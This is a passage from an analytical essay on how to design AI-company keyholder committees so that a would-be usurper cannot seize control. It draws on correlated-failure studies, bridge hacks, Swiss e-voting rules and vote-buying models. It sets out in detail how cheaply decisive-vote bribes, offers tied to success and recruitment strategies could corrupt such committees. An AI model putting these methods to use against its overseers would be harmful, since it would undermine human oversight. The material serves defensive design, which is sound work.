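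Seven machines are more than three times as likely as five to include the three liars needed, because there are 35 ways to choose three machines from seven and ten ways to choose three from five. A designer who looked only at *f* would conclude the opposite, since *f* is 1 for five machines and 2 for seven. The larger group is, however, more likely to stay available, at 99.997% compared with 99.90%.

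Frank and colleagues assume in these calculations that machines fail independently, although they criticise existing protocols for doing the same. They make the assumption for simplicity and describe modelling correlated failures as an open challenge. Correlated failures could easily outweigh the difference between using five machines and seven. If there were a one in a thousand chance of an event that corrupted every machine, both systems would be about 99.9% safe.

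Another of their examples is more useful for a committee with a known common cause. Seven machines each have an 8% chance of crashing. Replacing three with better machines that each have a 1% chance raises the system's safety from 99.88% to 99.98%. Requiring every quorum to include at least one of the better machines raises the chance of keeping the stored data to 99.994%.

A committee can use the same idea by requiring at least one approval from outside the group that shares a weakness. Suppose that three of five keyholders work for one company, that an event with a 1% chance would corrupt all three, and that each of the five also has the independent 5% chance of being corrupted. Under an ordinary 3-of-5 rule, the chance that enough keyholders are corrupted to act is 1.1%. Requiring one of the three approvals to come from an outsider lowers that chance to 0.2%. But the two outsiders can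 then block any action together, whereas blocking takes three people under the ordinary rule.

### Programs written separately that failed together

People who have never met can still fail together. Software engineers studied this in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and follows the majority, so a mistake in one does no harm unless others fail at the same time. The method's expected reliability depends on the assumption that programs written independently will fail independently.

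Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project and answered questions by email to avoid accidentally giving hints in conversation. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the entrance test would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them.

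Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on one million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, we would expect only about 126 such cases, given the programs' individual failure rates. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

The students could not have copied all of these errors from their classmates, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 cases, when about two would be expected by chance.

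Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to subtle mathematical mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Programs may share faults because some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

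The experiment used one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would hold for others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The two had concluded only that using several versions may improve reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), on The Shape of Code, points out that the subject has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

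The programmers made honest mistakes, so the experiment is relevant to keyholders whom a usurper deceives rather than recruits. Five keyholders who work for different employers and have never met may all approve the same misleading request because none of them understands the part that matters.

An organisation can test for this weakness by sending its keyholders harmless but improper requests and recording who approves each one. If each of five keyholders wrongly approves 5% of the requests, and their errors are independent, three or more should approve the same request about once in 860. If this happens twice in the first 50 requests, the organisation has found requests that its threshold cannot stop.

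A good result in such an exercise would not prove that the keyholders are independent. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. The same is true of committees. If a common cause affects one committee in a hundred, someone who studies 20 committees has an 82% chance of never seeing it.

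### Nine keys and one phished employee

Thefts from blockchain bridges give some idea of how often supposedly separate keyholders are connected. A bridge lets people move cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another, typically by locking the original tokens and issuing copies on the other chain. Many bridges release the locked tokens only when enough members of a group, often called validators, have signed. Validators are usually servers, and whoever runs a server controls its key. Some projects run all their validators themselves, as Belenkov, Callens and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a review of bridge thefts.

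*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) catalogues 72 bridge incidents between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. In 11 of them, with losses of $1.095 billion, the attackers obtained enough keys to approve a release. The details in the catalogue link eight of the 11, which account for about $983 million, to signers who were not independent of one another. One of the eight, the $82 million Orbit Bridge loss, is uncertain because the bridge's operator disputes that anyone stole its validators' keys.

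The connections were often quite ordinary:

| Bridge | Signers | What they shared | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company held four keys and could obtain a fifth signature | $540 million |
| Multichain, 2023 | A group of servers | One person's cloud account | $126 million |
| Poly Network, 2023 | A group of servers | One system for building software, from which the attacker took the keys | $4.4 million |
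| Force Bridge, 2025 | 3 of 4 | One company ran all four | $3.8 million |
| Shibarium, 2025 | 12 validators | One cloud account held ten of the keys | $2.4 million |
| AFX Trade, 2026 | Two-thirds of 7 | One control system had privileged access to all seven | $24 million |

The catalogue includes only bridges that suffered an incident. Many others may share control in the same way without ever having lost anything, so these figures do not measure how much shared control raises the risk of theft, but they show that the number of separate parties an attacker has to defeat can be far below the official threshold.

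Ronin is the blockchain behind the online game Axie Infinity, and the company Sky Mavis ran four of its nine validators. Withdrawals needed five signatures, so Sky Mavis could not approve a withdrawal alone. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), Sky Mavis asked for help with heavy traffic in November 2021, and Axie DAO, an organisation that ran another validator, gave it permission to sign various transactions on Axie DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

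In March 2022, an attacker deceived one Sky Mavis employee, used that person's access to reach the company's four validators, and obtained the fifth signature through the old permission. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user reported being unable to make a large withdrawal. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

The official rule required five signatures, but the way Sky Mavis had distributed the keys meant that two organisations could supply them. With the forgotten permission, one organisation was enough. The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much that permission increased the risk. In a 5-of-9 group where each member has an independent 5% chance of being corrupted, a 1% event that also corrupts four members gives the attacker enough keys with a probability of 0.23%. If the event corrupts five members, the probability rises to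 1%.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the network's first account of the theft, blamed "the small validator set" and raised the threshold to eight of nine. The attacker's five signatures would then have been three short. But two missing validators could now stop all withdrawals, and the company had originally set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind. Ronin also planned to expand to 21 validators and eventually to more than 100. That would help if separate organisations ran them and kept their systems apart, but not if one company controlled them all.

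Multichain's signers were servers that used multiparty computation, so that no single server held a whole key. The Fantom Foundation, which later sued the project, argued that the user agreement had promised servers "incapable of one-person control". In July 2023, Multichain confirmed that Chinese police had detained its chief executive and taken his computers and phones. According to the project's statement, reported by The Block, all the servers ran under his personal cloud account, and the rest of the team lost access when the police detained him.

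One person's account was therefore enough to use the keys and to stop everyone else from using them. The cryptography may have worked perfectly in preventing any one server from signing alone, but whoever controlled the account could still operate every server.

On 7 July, someone moved users' money out of Multichain without authorisation. The culprit's identity is disputed, and DL News describes the suspicions in *Singapore court ruling fans suspicions the $125m Multichain hack was an inside job*. The weakness would have been the same whether the culprit was a stranger or an insider.

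Ronin and Multichain are examples of shared control, and neither is evidence that several keyholders conspired. The Ronin attacker didn't need to recruit any keyholders, because he or she deceived an employee and then took the keys. A defender should count keys under shared control as belonging to one keyholder from the start. By contrast, five people who work for the same company can each still refuse, though a common cause makes them more likely to give in together.

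Sometimes signers have different owners but share a source of information. In April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge, which accepted any message that a single verifier had approved. The attacker corrupted the data that the verifier used to check what had happened on the other blockchain. A second verifier could have caught the false message, but only if it used a different source of data.

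Ahmadvand and colleagues test for independence when they rate blockchain bridges. They check whether the signers share an organisation, an account with an infrastructure provider, an upstream supplier or the software that reads the other blockchain, and they score the bridge on the worst of the four. If the signers' identities are unknown, the bridge gets two points out of five. Ahmadvand and colleagues add that having different addresses does not make signers independent. The same caution applies to a committee whose members have different job titles.

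### Switzerland's attempt to require independence

Swiss law requires independence among the "control components" used in internet voting. These are separate machines, arranged in groups of four, that help process votes and produce proofs that nobody has altered them. Under the Ordinance on Electronic Voting, issued by the Federal Chancellery (2022), voting secrecy and the proofs must hold even if only one component in each group works correctly.

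An attacker must therefore corrupt all four components, so the system is very strong only if they are independent. If each component has an independent 5% chance of corruption, the chance that all four are corrupted is about 0.0006%. Adding a 1% chance that a common cause corrupts all four makes this about 1,600 times higher.

The ordinance says that trust in the components comes from their diverse design and the independence of their operation and supervision. Its detailed rules include the following:

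- A person with physical or logical access to one control component may not have access to any other.
- Nobody should be able to reach a component without another person becoming aware of it.
- The components' hardware, operating systems and monitoring systems should be as distinct as possible.
- Each component must be a physical device, and the components should be on different local networks.

*Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2025) covers how well Swiss Post, which runs the system, followed the rules. On 17 September 2025, the examiners visited one of the data centres and found that all six members of the team had access to all four control components. The log of the latest physical work on the machines listed only one person, although two should have been involved.

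The rules had been in force for more than three years. If the team had followed them, physical access to all four components would have required at least four people, but in practice one person was enough. That person would still have needed to alter the machines without setting off other controls, so the finding does not mean that one employee could have changed an election result. But the separation that the ordinance relied on was missing, and reviewing documents alone would probably not have revealed this.

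Swiss Post corrected both problems within three months. Each component now has its own rack and lock, with the rack keys in separate safes. Staff who work on the machines do not know the codes to these safes, so somebody else has to let them in. Adamiste accepted the changes based on a report from Swiss Post. Separate locks help only as long as nobody can open all the safes, so the organisation has to keep checking who knows which code.

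Even perfect compliance would leave some common causes. The ordinance allows a canton to delegate the control components to a private operator, and Swiss Post runs all four. The people who look after them therefore have the same employer and live under the same government. The rules make it hard for one dishonest technician to reach every machine, but they protect less against an instruction from senior management that several technicians each carry out on their own component.

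### Common causes among people

Machines share software and cloud accounts, and people can share an employer, a friend or a political cause. Most of these connections between people don't appear in any log, but a defender can still ask specific questions about each one.

| Common cause | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Employer | How many keyholders would lose their pay, shares or work visa if one organisation dismissed them? |
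| Chain of command | How many report to the same person, directly or through other managers? |
| Friendship or family | How many have close personal or financial ties to one another, or to a likely usurper? |
| Ideology | How many would approve a forbidden action if they heard the justification most likely to persuade them? |
| Jurisdiction | How many could one government compel, arrest or deport? |
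| Appointment | How many did one person choose, and how many could that person remove? |

In each case, the defender compares the largest number with *k*, the number needed to act, and with *n* − *k* + 1, the number needed to block. Suppose that a 3-of-5 committee has these members:

| Keyholder | Employer | Country | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of security | The company | United States | Chief executive |
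| Head of research | The company | United States | Chief executive |
| Professor | A university | United Kingdom | Chief executive |
| Auditor | An audit firm | United States | The board |
| Retired judge | None | United Kingdom | The board |

The company employs only two keyholders, so the committee passes the test for employers. But the chief executive chose three and may have picked sympathetic people. Three also live in the United States, whose government could pressure all of them. Either group of three could act on its own or block the others from acting.

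If the board chose the professor, it would have chosen three of the five members, so the problem of appointments would remain. A committee of five needs at least three appointing bodies if each is to fill fewer than three seats. The same minimum applies to 2 of 3, 4 of 7 and any other rule with *n* = 2*k* − 1. The bodies must also be separate in fact, so a chief executive and a board under the chief executive's control count as one body.

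Employment and appointment are fairly easy to check from contracts and minutes. An organisation chart is a good start for checking the chain of command, but it may omit informal authority. For example, a founder who has left the company might still get what he asks for by telephoning three former subordinates. A defender can test for informal authority in an exercise by having a senior person ask several keyholders to approve something improper, and counting how many do so without asking why. Keyholders should know that such exercises take place, but not when, so that they have an acceptable reason to question an order.

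Friendships are harder to discover. Keyholders can declare to someone outside the organisation their family relationships, loans, joint investments and long periods of working together. That person checks whether any group of connected keyholders is too large. Some keyholders will forget a relationship or prefer not to mention it. Members of a committee are also likely to become friends if they work together for years, so the declarations need regular updates.

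Independent keyholders can know and talk to one another, and they need to be able to warn one another about contradictory orders and suspicious requests. Knight and Leveson's students obeyed an instruction not to talk, as far as anyone knows, and still made the same mistakes. The defender wants to separate whatever could influence the keyholders, such as their salaries, superiors and sources of information.

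People with no other connection can share an ideology. Five keyholders from different organisations might all believe that a rival country is about to build a dangerous AI system, and all approve an emergency measure that gives one person control. One way to test for this is to give keyholders realistic scenarios in which somebody offers a good reason to break the rules, and see whether the same reason persuades most of them. This is better than asking about their politics, which would reveal little about this risk and could help a usurper choose loyal members. People may behave differently in a real emergency, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

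Jurisdiction matters most when the usurper might control a government. Keyholders in several countries are harder to arrest together, but the defender should also check where their machines and backup keys are. Spreading keyholders abroad also gives foreign governments a chance to obtain a key or block an action. With a 3-of-5 rule and no more than two keyholders in any country, one government that controlled all its local keyholders could not authorize or block an action alone.

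Testing each cause separately can miss a usurper who has several kinds of influence. In the committee above, the head of research might be planning a takeover. The head of security is a close friend, and the retired judge shares the head of research's belief that a rival country is about to build a dangerous AI system. Together, these two connections give the head of research enough approvals, but none of the six questions would identify the three people as a group. The defender should therefore also count how many keyholders each likely usurper could influence by any means.

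Connections between keyholders can help the defender. If two keyholders belong to rival parties, an offer that appeals to one may make the other more suspicious, so the chance of corrupting both may be lower than if they were independent. But the rivalry has to concern what is at stake. For example, two politicians who disagree about taxes may both be willing to let the same general take command of an automated army.

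If the defender cannot tell whether two keyholders are connected, it is safer to count them as connected until evidence shows otherwise. At Ronin, the connection that mattered was a permission that everyone believed had ended three months earlier.

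## Estimating what it costs to win keyholders over

Five unconnected keyholders may still all accept a large enough offer. A fault bound doesn't account for this because it treats the number of corrupted participants as fixed, and a usurper with money or high office to offer can increase that number. The defender therefore also needs to ask which keyholders would help the usurper and what it would take to persuade them.

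### Three types of participant

Computer scientists have studied this problem in services that no single organisation controls. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, designed a backup system for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory, who store copies of one another's files. Any of them could save effort by neglecting a neighbour's data. A guarantee that holds only while less than a third of the group misbehaves is of little use if everyone has a reason to. The paper therefore sorts participants into three types:

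- Byzantine participants may do anything, as in the classical models.
- Altruistic participants follow the rules exactly, even when they would gain by breaking them.
- Rational participants break the rules if and only if they benefit overall.

The backup system tolerates up to (*n* − 2)/3 Byzantine participants and assumes that all the others are rational rather than altruistic, so following the rules has to be in their interest. A group needs eight members to tolerate two Byzantine ones, compared with seven under the classical bound.

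Signed messages that contradict each other prove misbehaviour. Silence is harder to deal with, because it is one participant's word against another's. The others can refuse to serve a participant who fails to send an expected message, or give extra work to one who replies late.

These incentives work on people who want the service to continue, but a usurper can offer a keyholder far more than a place on the committee is worth. Aiyer and colleagues also assume that rational participants do not collude, and count any who do as Byzantine. A keyholder who joins a plot for money therefore counts toward the fault bound, and the model does not predict how many keyholders will do so.

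The obvious way to estimate the cost of winning keyholders over is to put a price on each one and add up the lowest prices until there are enough approvals. Suppose that three of the five would help for $50,000, $200,000 and $1 million, and that the other two would refuse any offer. A usurper would need $1.25 million to get three approvals and could not buy a fourth. By this estimate, every extra approval required makes the safeguard more expensive to corrupt. The estimate can be too low if recruits don't cooperate with one another, and far too high if the usurper designs the bribes cleverly.

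### Conspirators who keep their shares to themselves

Shamir's scheme lets three holders rebuild a secret but gives them no reason to do so. Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague raised this problem in 2004 and called it rational secret sharing. Lin and colleagues describe the field as the study of when self-interested parties will follow a cryptographic protocol as its designers intended.

Suppose three holders under a 3-of-5 rule agree to send one another their shares at the same moment. Each wants above all to learn the secret, and would also prefer the others not to learn it. If the other two send their shares, a holder learns the secret whether or not they send their own, and can keep it from the others by sending nothing. If either of the others sends nothing, the holder cannot learn the secret whatever they do. Withholding is therefore never worse and sometimes better, and if all three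 reason this way, nobody sends anything.

This could trouble thieves who plan to decrypt a model and sell it, since each would rather be the only seller. It is less of an obstacle to a usurper who wants the keyholders to approve an action, because the keyholders don't need to keep anything from one another and the usurper can pay for each approval as it arrives. The same motive can also hurt the organisation if self-interested holders refuse to help recover a key it needs.

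### Paying only for decisive votes

A usurper may be able to buy a committee for less than the price of one member. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows this with an example of three neighbours and a property developer, and the same argument works for five keyholders.

Suppose that a request needs three of five approvals, and that each keyholder would lose the equivalent of $100,000 if it passed. Left alone, they would all refuse. The usurper makes each of them the same offer: "I will pay you $1 to approve, and another $100,000 if your approval turns out to be decisive." An approval is decisive if exactly two others approve, because the request would then fail without it. Each keyholder faces these outcomes:

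| Other keyholders who approve | Outcome of refusing | Outcome of approving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Request fails: $0 | Request fails: gain of $1 |
| 2 | Request fails: $0 | Request passes, with full compensation: gain of $1 |
| 3 or 4 | Request passes: loss of $100,000 | Request passes: loss of $99,999 |

Approving leaves each keyholder $1 better off whatever the others do, so all five approve. None of the five approvals is decisive, because the other four would still be enough if any one keyholder had refused. The usurper pays $5 in total, and the keyholders lose almost $500,000 between them. A keyholder with sole control would have demanded more than $100,000.

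Raising *k* makes no difference until the rule requires everyone:

| Rule | Cost of compensating just enough keyholders | Cost with bribes for decisive votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | $200,000 | $5 |
| 3 of 5 | $300,000 | $5 |
| 4 of 5 | $400,000 | $5 |
| 5 of 5 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Under a 5-of-5 rule, every approval is decisive, so the usurper has to compensate every keyholder. Dal Bó proves that a usurper can capture a committee of any size at almost no cost under any rule short of unanimity. But unanimity also lets any one member block a decision, which is why the IACR abandoned it after a trustee lost a key.

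The result holds only if the usurper can see how each keyholder voted, the keyholders believe the promise, and they cannot make binding contracts with one another. An informal agreement to refuse would not be enough, because each keyholder would still do better by breaking it. If they could enforce fines on anyone who approved, they could make the bribes as expensive as they liked.

The hardest condition to meet may be that every keyholder must be sure the usurper would pay the $100,000 if he owed it, even though he never has to pay it if the plan works. Dal Bó is thinking of buyers such as large corporations, which deal with one legislature after another and want a reputation for paying. Someone who intends to seize power once has no such record. The usurper would also need $300,000 available in case exactly three people approved.

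The plan also requires the usurper to win over at least four people under a 3-of-5 rule, because with only three, each one would be decisive. Adding a recruit saves money, but every recruit is another person who might report the plot.

### Secret approvals and a right to demand unanimity

If the usurper cannot see individual votes, he can pay only according to the overall result. He might promise three keyholders slightly more than $100,000 each if the request passes, which raises the cost from $5 to about $300,000. Bribes based on the number of votes might still work cheaply, but they would have to be public.

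Secrecy is difficult to enforce on keyholders. A keyholder who wants to be paid can photograph the approval screen as proof, or hand over their key share if they have one. Secrecy also prevents the organisation from finding out who approved an abuse. Dal Bó examines this trade-off by supposing that members lose their positions if others see them approve a bad request, and that if votes are secret, the whole committee is replaced when a bad request passes.

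With five members, a $100,000 loss from the request itself, and positions worth different amounts, his formulas give these costs of capture:

| Value of keeping the position | Public votes | Secret votes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Almost nothing | $300,000 |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | $360,000 |
| $150,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| $200,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Secrecy protects the committee better until the position is worth $150,000. Above that, the costs are equal, but public votes also let the organisation dismiss the right people. Dal Bó concludes that votes should stay secret unless the pressure on individual members is both strong and well informed. An organisation could try to get some of the benefits of each by showing the names of approvers to an independent auditor but not to its own executives.

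Another defence is to let members change the rule after they hear the offers. Suppose any two of the five can demand, by secret ballot, that a particular request be unanimous. The usurper then has to pay four members not to demand it, which costs about $400,000. If the demand needs all five votes, he has to pay only one member, at a cost of about $100,000. If one vote is enough, he has to pay all five, which costs $500,000, but every member effectively has a veto. Letting any two members demand unanimity seems a reasonable compromise for rare and dangerous requests, though not for an off-switch that must work quickly.

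### Buying more approvals than the rule requires

A usurper who cannot make bribes depend on whether a vote is decisive may still save money by bribing extra people. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a buyer who offers a fixed sum for each vote in favour. The members dislike the proposal to different degrees, and each knows only his or her own loss, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, even if the members respond in the worst way for her.

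If two of three votes are enough and she bribes only two members, both votes are decisive, so she must pay each member 1, in case their loss is that high, for a total of 2. If she bribes all three, each knows that the proposal may pass without them, so they compare the bribe with their loss multiplied by the chance that their vote is decisive. When the other two accept only if their losses are below some level *v*, that chance is 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose loss is exactly *v* therefore expects to lose 2*v*²(1 − *v*) by accepting, which is never more than 8/27. A bribe slightly above 8/27 wins over all three members for a total of about 8/9, less than half the cost of bribing two.

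Applying the same formula to larger committees shows how slowly the cost rises:

| Rule | Cost of bribing just enough members | Cost of bribing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 1.18 |

Doubling the number of approvals from two to four raises the lower price by only about a third. Louis-Sidois and Musolff give the example of a chief executive who wants board members to approve a proposal against their interests. If the members expect the proposal to pass whatever they do, small favours may be enough. The usurper can create that expectation by telling each keyholder that the others have already agreed, much as Davidson's coup plotter tells each soldier that the army has changed sides.

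A rival buyer is another reason to seek a larger majority. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that a bare majority is usually not the cheapest to buy if the losing side always gets a last chance to win members back. Suppose a request needs approval from three of five keyholders, none of whom has a preference of their own, and a rival will spend up to $300,000 to stop it.

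If the usurper buys three keyholders, the rival needs to win back only one, so the usurper must pay each of them $300,000 to keep the rival from outbidding. If the usurper buys four, the rival needs to win back two, and $150,000 each is enough. If the usurper buys all five, the rival needs three, and $100,000 each is enough. Buying more keyholders therefore lowers the total from $900,000 to $600,000 and then to $500,000.

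Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted a counterexample to one of their original propositions and added an assumption to repair it, but the general argument for larger majorities does not depend on it. An organisation can itself act as the rival buyer by rewarding keyholders for refusing improper requests, which makes them more expensive to buy. Dal Bó notes that near-free capture disappears if a second buyer is already competing. Capture can still be nearly free if entering the competition costs even a little, so a defender who waits for signs of bribery before offering anything may be too late.

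### What a penalty has to cover

Organisations can also deter keyholders by threatening them with a loss. This works on a self-interested group if the loss would be at least as large as the gain from betrayal, but one betrayal may bring gains for years. Lin and colleagues calculate the penalty needed to deter a group that holds a decryption key from selling it.

They divide time into rounds, such as days, each with its own secret data. A group leaks once, pays a penalty and takes no further part. If it leaks in round *t*, its gain is the total value of every round that the buyer can then read, with later rounds counting for less if the group prefers money sooner. The group chooses the most profitable moment, so it is deterred if and only if

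penalty ≥ the largest total value that a single leak can unlock.

If each of *T* rounds is worth 1 and one key opens them all, the group does best by selling in the first round, so the penalty must be at least *T*. If each leak opens only its own round, a penalty of 1 is enough. For data worth $1,000 a day, the necessary penalty is $365,000 if one key works for a year and $1,000 if each leak opens only one day's data. Frequent key replacement therefore reduces the necessary penalty.

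The difference matters when choosing what an AI company's keyholders should control. A stolen approval is worth only as much as the one model change it permits, while a stolen signing key is worth as much as all the changes the thief can make before the company replaces it. A decrypted copy of the model may stay useful for as long as the model does, so the penalty for leaking it would have to cover that whole period.

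Lin and colleagues also divide the penalty among the members. If any group large enough to act can earn the same $300,000, each member of a 3-of-5 committee must stand to lose $100,000. Under 4 of 5, $75,000 each is enough, because at least four people must share the gain. A higher *k* helps here because the members receive the proceeds, whereas in Dal Bó's model they are tricked into approving for nothing.

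These figures apply only if punishment is certain. If the organisation might not identify the group, the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability of identification. In one of the paper's examples, a 40% chance of a $500,000 fine counts as a penalty of $200,000. That would deter the sale of a single period's data worth $50,000, but not the sale of a permanent key worth $1 million. The calculation also depends on leakers losing their positions, because undetected leakers would receive the replacement keys and could sell those too.

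Prost (2026), in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, describes a system that fails this test. In an earlier version of his inheritance scheme, each person who held a share of the key to a will put down a deposit. The holders could pool their shares without leaving a trace, so a bribe only had to exceed the deposit times the very small chance of losing it. Prost's revision also requires a reading from a physical object that other people keep, so a briber has to win over two kinds of holder. His security arguments are informal.

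### Whether more conspirators are easier to catch

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar calculation to an inventor who wants to show an idea to an investor without losing it. Programs acting for the two sides negotiate inside secure hardware, and the inventor's secret is split among several hardware providers, any *k* of whom could rebuild it. Colluding providers share the secret's value equally if they escape detection, and each pays a penalty if caught. The secret is safe if it is worth less than a limit that depends on *k*, the penalty and the chance *p* of detecting a breach.

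The paper's derivation is inconsistent in a way that affects the result. Its starting inequality treats the providers as caught only if all *k* breaches are detected, but its final formula treats them as caught if at least one is. The final formula makes more sense, because one discovered breach would normally expose the theft. But it assumes that each breach has an independent chance of discovery. If all the breaches appear in one log that somebody may or may not read, extra conspirators do not make detection more likely.

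With a 20% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty for each provider, the three assumptions give very different limits:

| Colluders needed | Caught if any breach is detected | One shared chance of detection | Caught only if every breach is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 3 | $2.9 million | $750,000 | $24,000 |
| 5 | $10.3 million | $1.25 million | $1,600 |

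If a single log was the only way to catch five corrupt keyholders, a designer who relied on the first column could overestimate the protection they provide by a factor of eight. If investigators needed proof against all five before they could punish any of them, the threshold would reduce protection.

### Penalties that end when the plot succeeds

All these calculations assume that someone will still be able to enforce the penalty. A successful embezzler remains subject to the law, but someone who seizes a government can pardon his helpers, and someone who seizes a company can cancel its disciplinary cases. Lin and colleagues fix the probability of detection and the size of the fine in advance, so their theorem does not cover a plot that changes either, and the effect of such a plot has to be inferred from their model.

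If a plot succeeds with probability *q* and its members are punished only if it fails, their expected penalty is (1 − *q*) times the official one. With an 80% chance of success, a penalty of 100 deters no more than a guaranteed penalty of 20. To restore the original deterrent, the organisation would have to raise the penalty to 500, which may be impossible if 100 already represents a long prison sentence and the loss of everything the keyholder owns.

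The usurper can also pay from the prize. A recruit who receives a reward *R* only if the plot succeeds, and pays a penalty *F* only if it fails, expects to gain from joining unless

(1 − *q*)*F* ≥ *qR*.

| Chance of success | Penalty needed to deter a recruit offered a reward of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 400 |
| 95% | 1,900 |

Dal Bó observes that a buyer who promises fixed payments for individual votes needs the money beforehand, because she must pay even if the proposal fails. Payments that depend on success, such as a ministry or a share of the company, don't require money beforehand, so a usurper who has none can still make large offers.

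The chance of success also changes as people join. If the first recruit thinks the plot has a 30% chance of success, a penalty of 100 for failure counts as 70. By the time the third recruit is deciding, the chance may have risen to 80%, and the same penalty counts as 20. Each keyholder decides based on their own estimate, so a usurper gains by exaggerating how many people have already agreed.

But a successful usurper may refuse to pay. Courts that can no longer punish the recruits cannot enforce the promises made to them either, and a new ruler may consider people who have already betrayed one employer dangerous. Recruits who anticipate this should discount the reward. If they expect a successful usurper to pay only half the time, the penalty needed to deter them at an 80% chance of success falls from 400 to 200.

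Organisations can respond by making penalties harder to cancel. For example, a trustee in another country could hold a large deferred payment for a keyholder and release it only if an independent body confirms that the keyholder followed the rules. A delay between approval and action gives that body time to impose the penalty before the usurper benefits. The usurper could still offer to replace the lost money, so these measures raise the price of winning a keyholder over but don't make it impossible.

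Making the plot less likely to succeed is more effective, because it increases the expected penalty and reduces the expected reward. Lowering the chance of success from 80% to 40% triples the expected penalty from 20 to 60 and halves the expected value of any reward that depends on success. A working off-switch or a second committee can therefore deter keyholders on the first committee if they know about it and believe the usurper does not control it.

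### People who will not sell

Many people would refuse to help someone seize power whatever the offer, perhaps because they believed it was wrong or couldn't face their families afterwards. In the models by Lin and colleagues and by Stephenson and colleagues, a large enough gain always outweighs the penalty, so nobody refuses on principle. A defender who used only those models would probably overestimate how easily money could corrupt a committee.

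Other models include participants who act on principle. Aiyer and colleagues describe altruistic participants who follow the rules even against their own interest. Dal Bó considers members who dislike voting against their conscience, and others who never accept bribes. Members who dislike approving must be paid more even when their votes are not decisive. If each of five keyholders would need $50,000 to act against their conscience, the $5 capture costs about $250,000.

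Members who never accept bribes can make a much larger difference. Dal Bó points out that with enough of them, a committee can prevent near-free capture without requiring unanimity, because every corruptible member becomes decisive. In the five-person example, the costs under a 3-of-5 rule would be:

| Keyholders who would refuse any bribe | Keyholders left to bribe | Cost of three approvals |
|---|---|---|
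| 0 | 5 | $5 |
| 1 | 4 | $4 |
| 2 | 3 | $300,000 |
| 3 | 2 | Impossible by bribery |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, one keyholder who cannot be bribed barely changes the price, because the usurper needs only three of the other four. If two cannot be bribed, the usurper needs all three of the others, so any one of them can block the attempt. If three cannot be bribed, bribery cannot succeed. Under a 4-of-5 rule, one such keyholder raises the cost to $400,000, and two make it impossible to buy the committee. A higher threshold therefore adds the most protection when some keyholders cannot be bribed.

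It is hard to know in advance which keyholders would refuse. Nearly all would say they would, but few have faced a serious offer. Someone who would never take money might agree for national security, or to protect a child from a threat. Even if a defender has good evidence that two of five keyholders would refuse, it is still worth calculating the cost with only one refusing, which in this example lowers it from $300,000 to $4.

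## Estimating the risk that a plot is reported

A usurper may know no better than the defender which keyholders would refuse to join him. To find out, he has to ask them, and anyone he asks may report him. The standard models leave out this step, which may be the most dangerous part of a human plot for the usurper.

### A simple estimate

Suppose each person the usurper approaches accepts with probability *a*, reports him with probability *r*, and otherwise refuses but stays silent. He asks one person at a time until he has *k* recruits or somebody reports him. A silent refusal only sends him on to the next candidate, so we can ignore it and look at the answers that matter. Each of these is an acceptance with probability *a*/(*a* + *r*), and he needs *k* acceptances before the first report:

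chance of success = (*a*/(*a* + *r*))ᵏ.

With the invented values *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, the chance is 75% for one recruit, 42% for three and 24% for five. If the usurper holds a key himself, or can get some approvals by deception, the exponent is only the number of recruits he still needs.

The formula also assumes that he never runs out of candidates. At these rates he has to approach an average of 2.5 people for each recruit, or 7.5 people for three, and a committee of five is too small for that. To get three recruits from five keyholders, he can afford at most two silent refusals. The chance of this is

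0.3³ × (1 + 3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.6²) ≈ 13%,

where the three terms in brackets cover zero, one and two refusals along the way.

| Recruits needed | Unlimited candidates | Only five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 69% |
| 2 | 56% | 37% |
| 3 | 42% | 13% |
| 4 | 32% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.2% |

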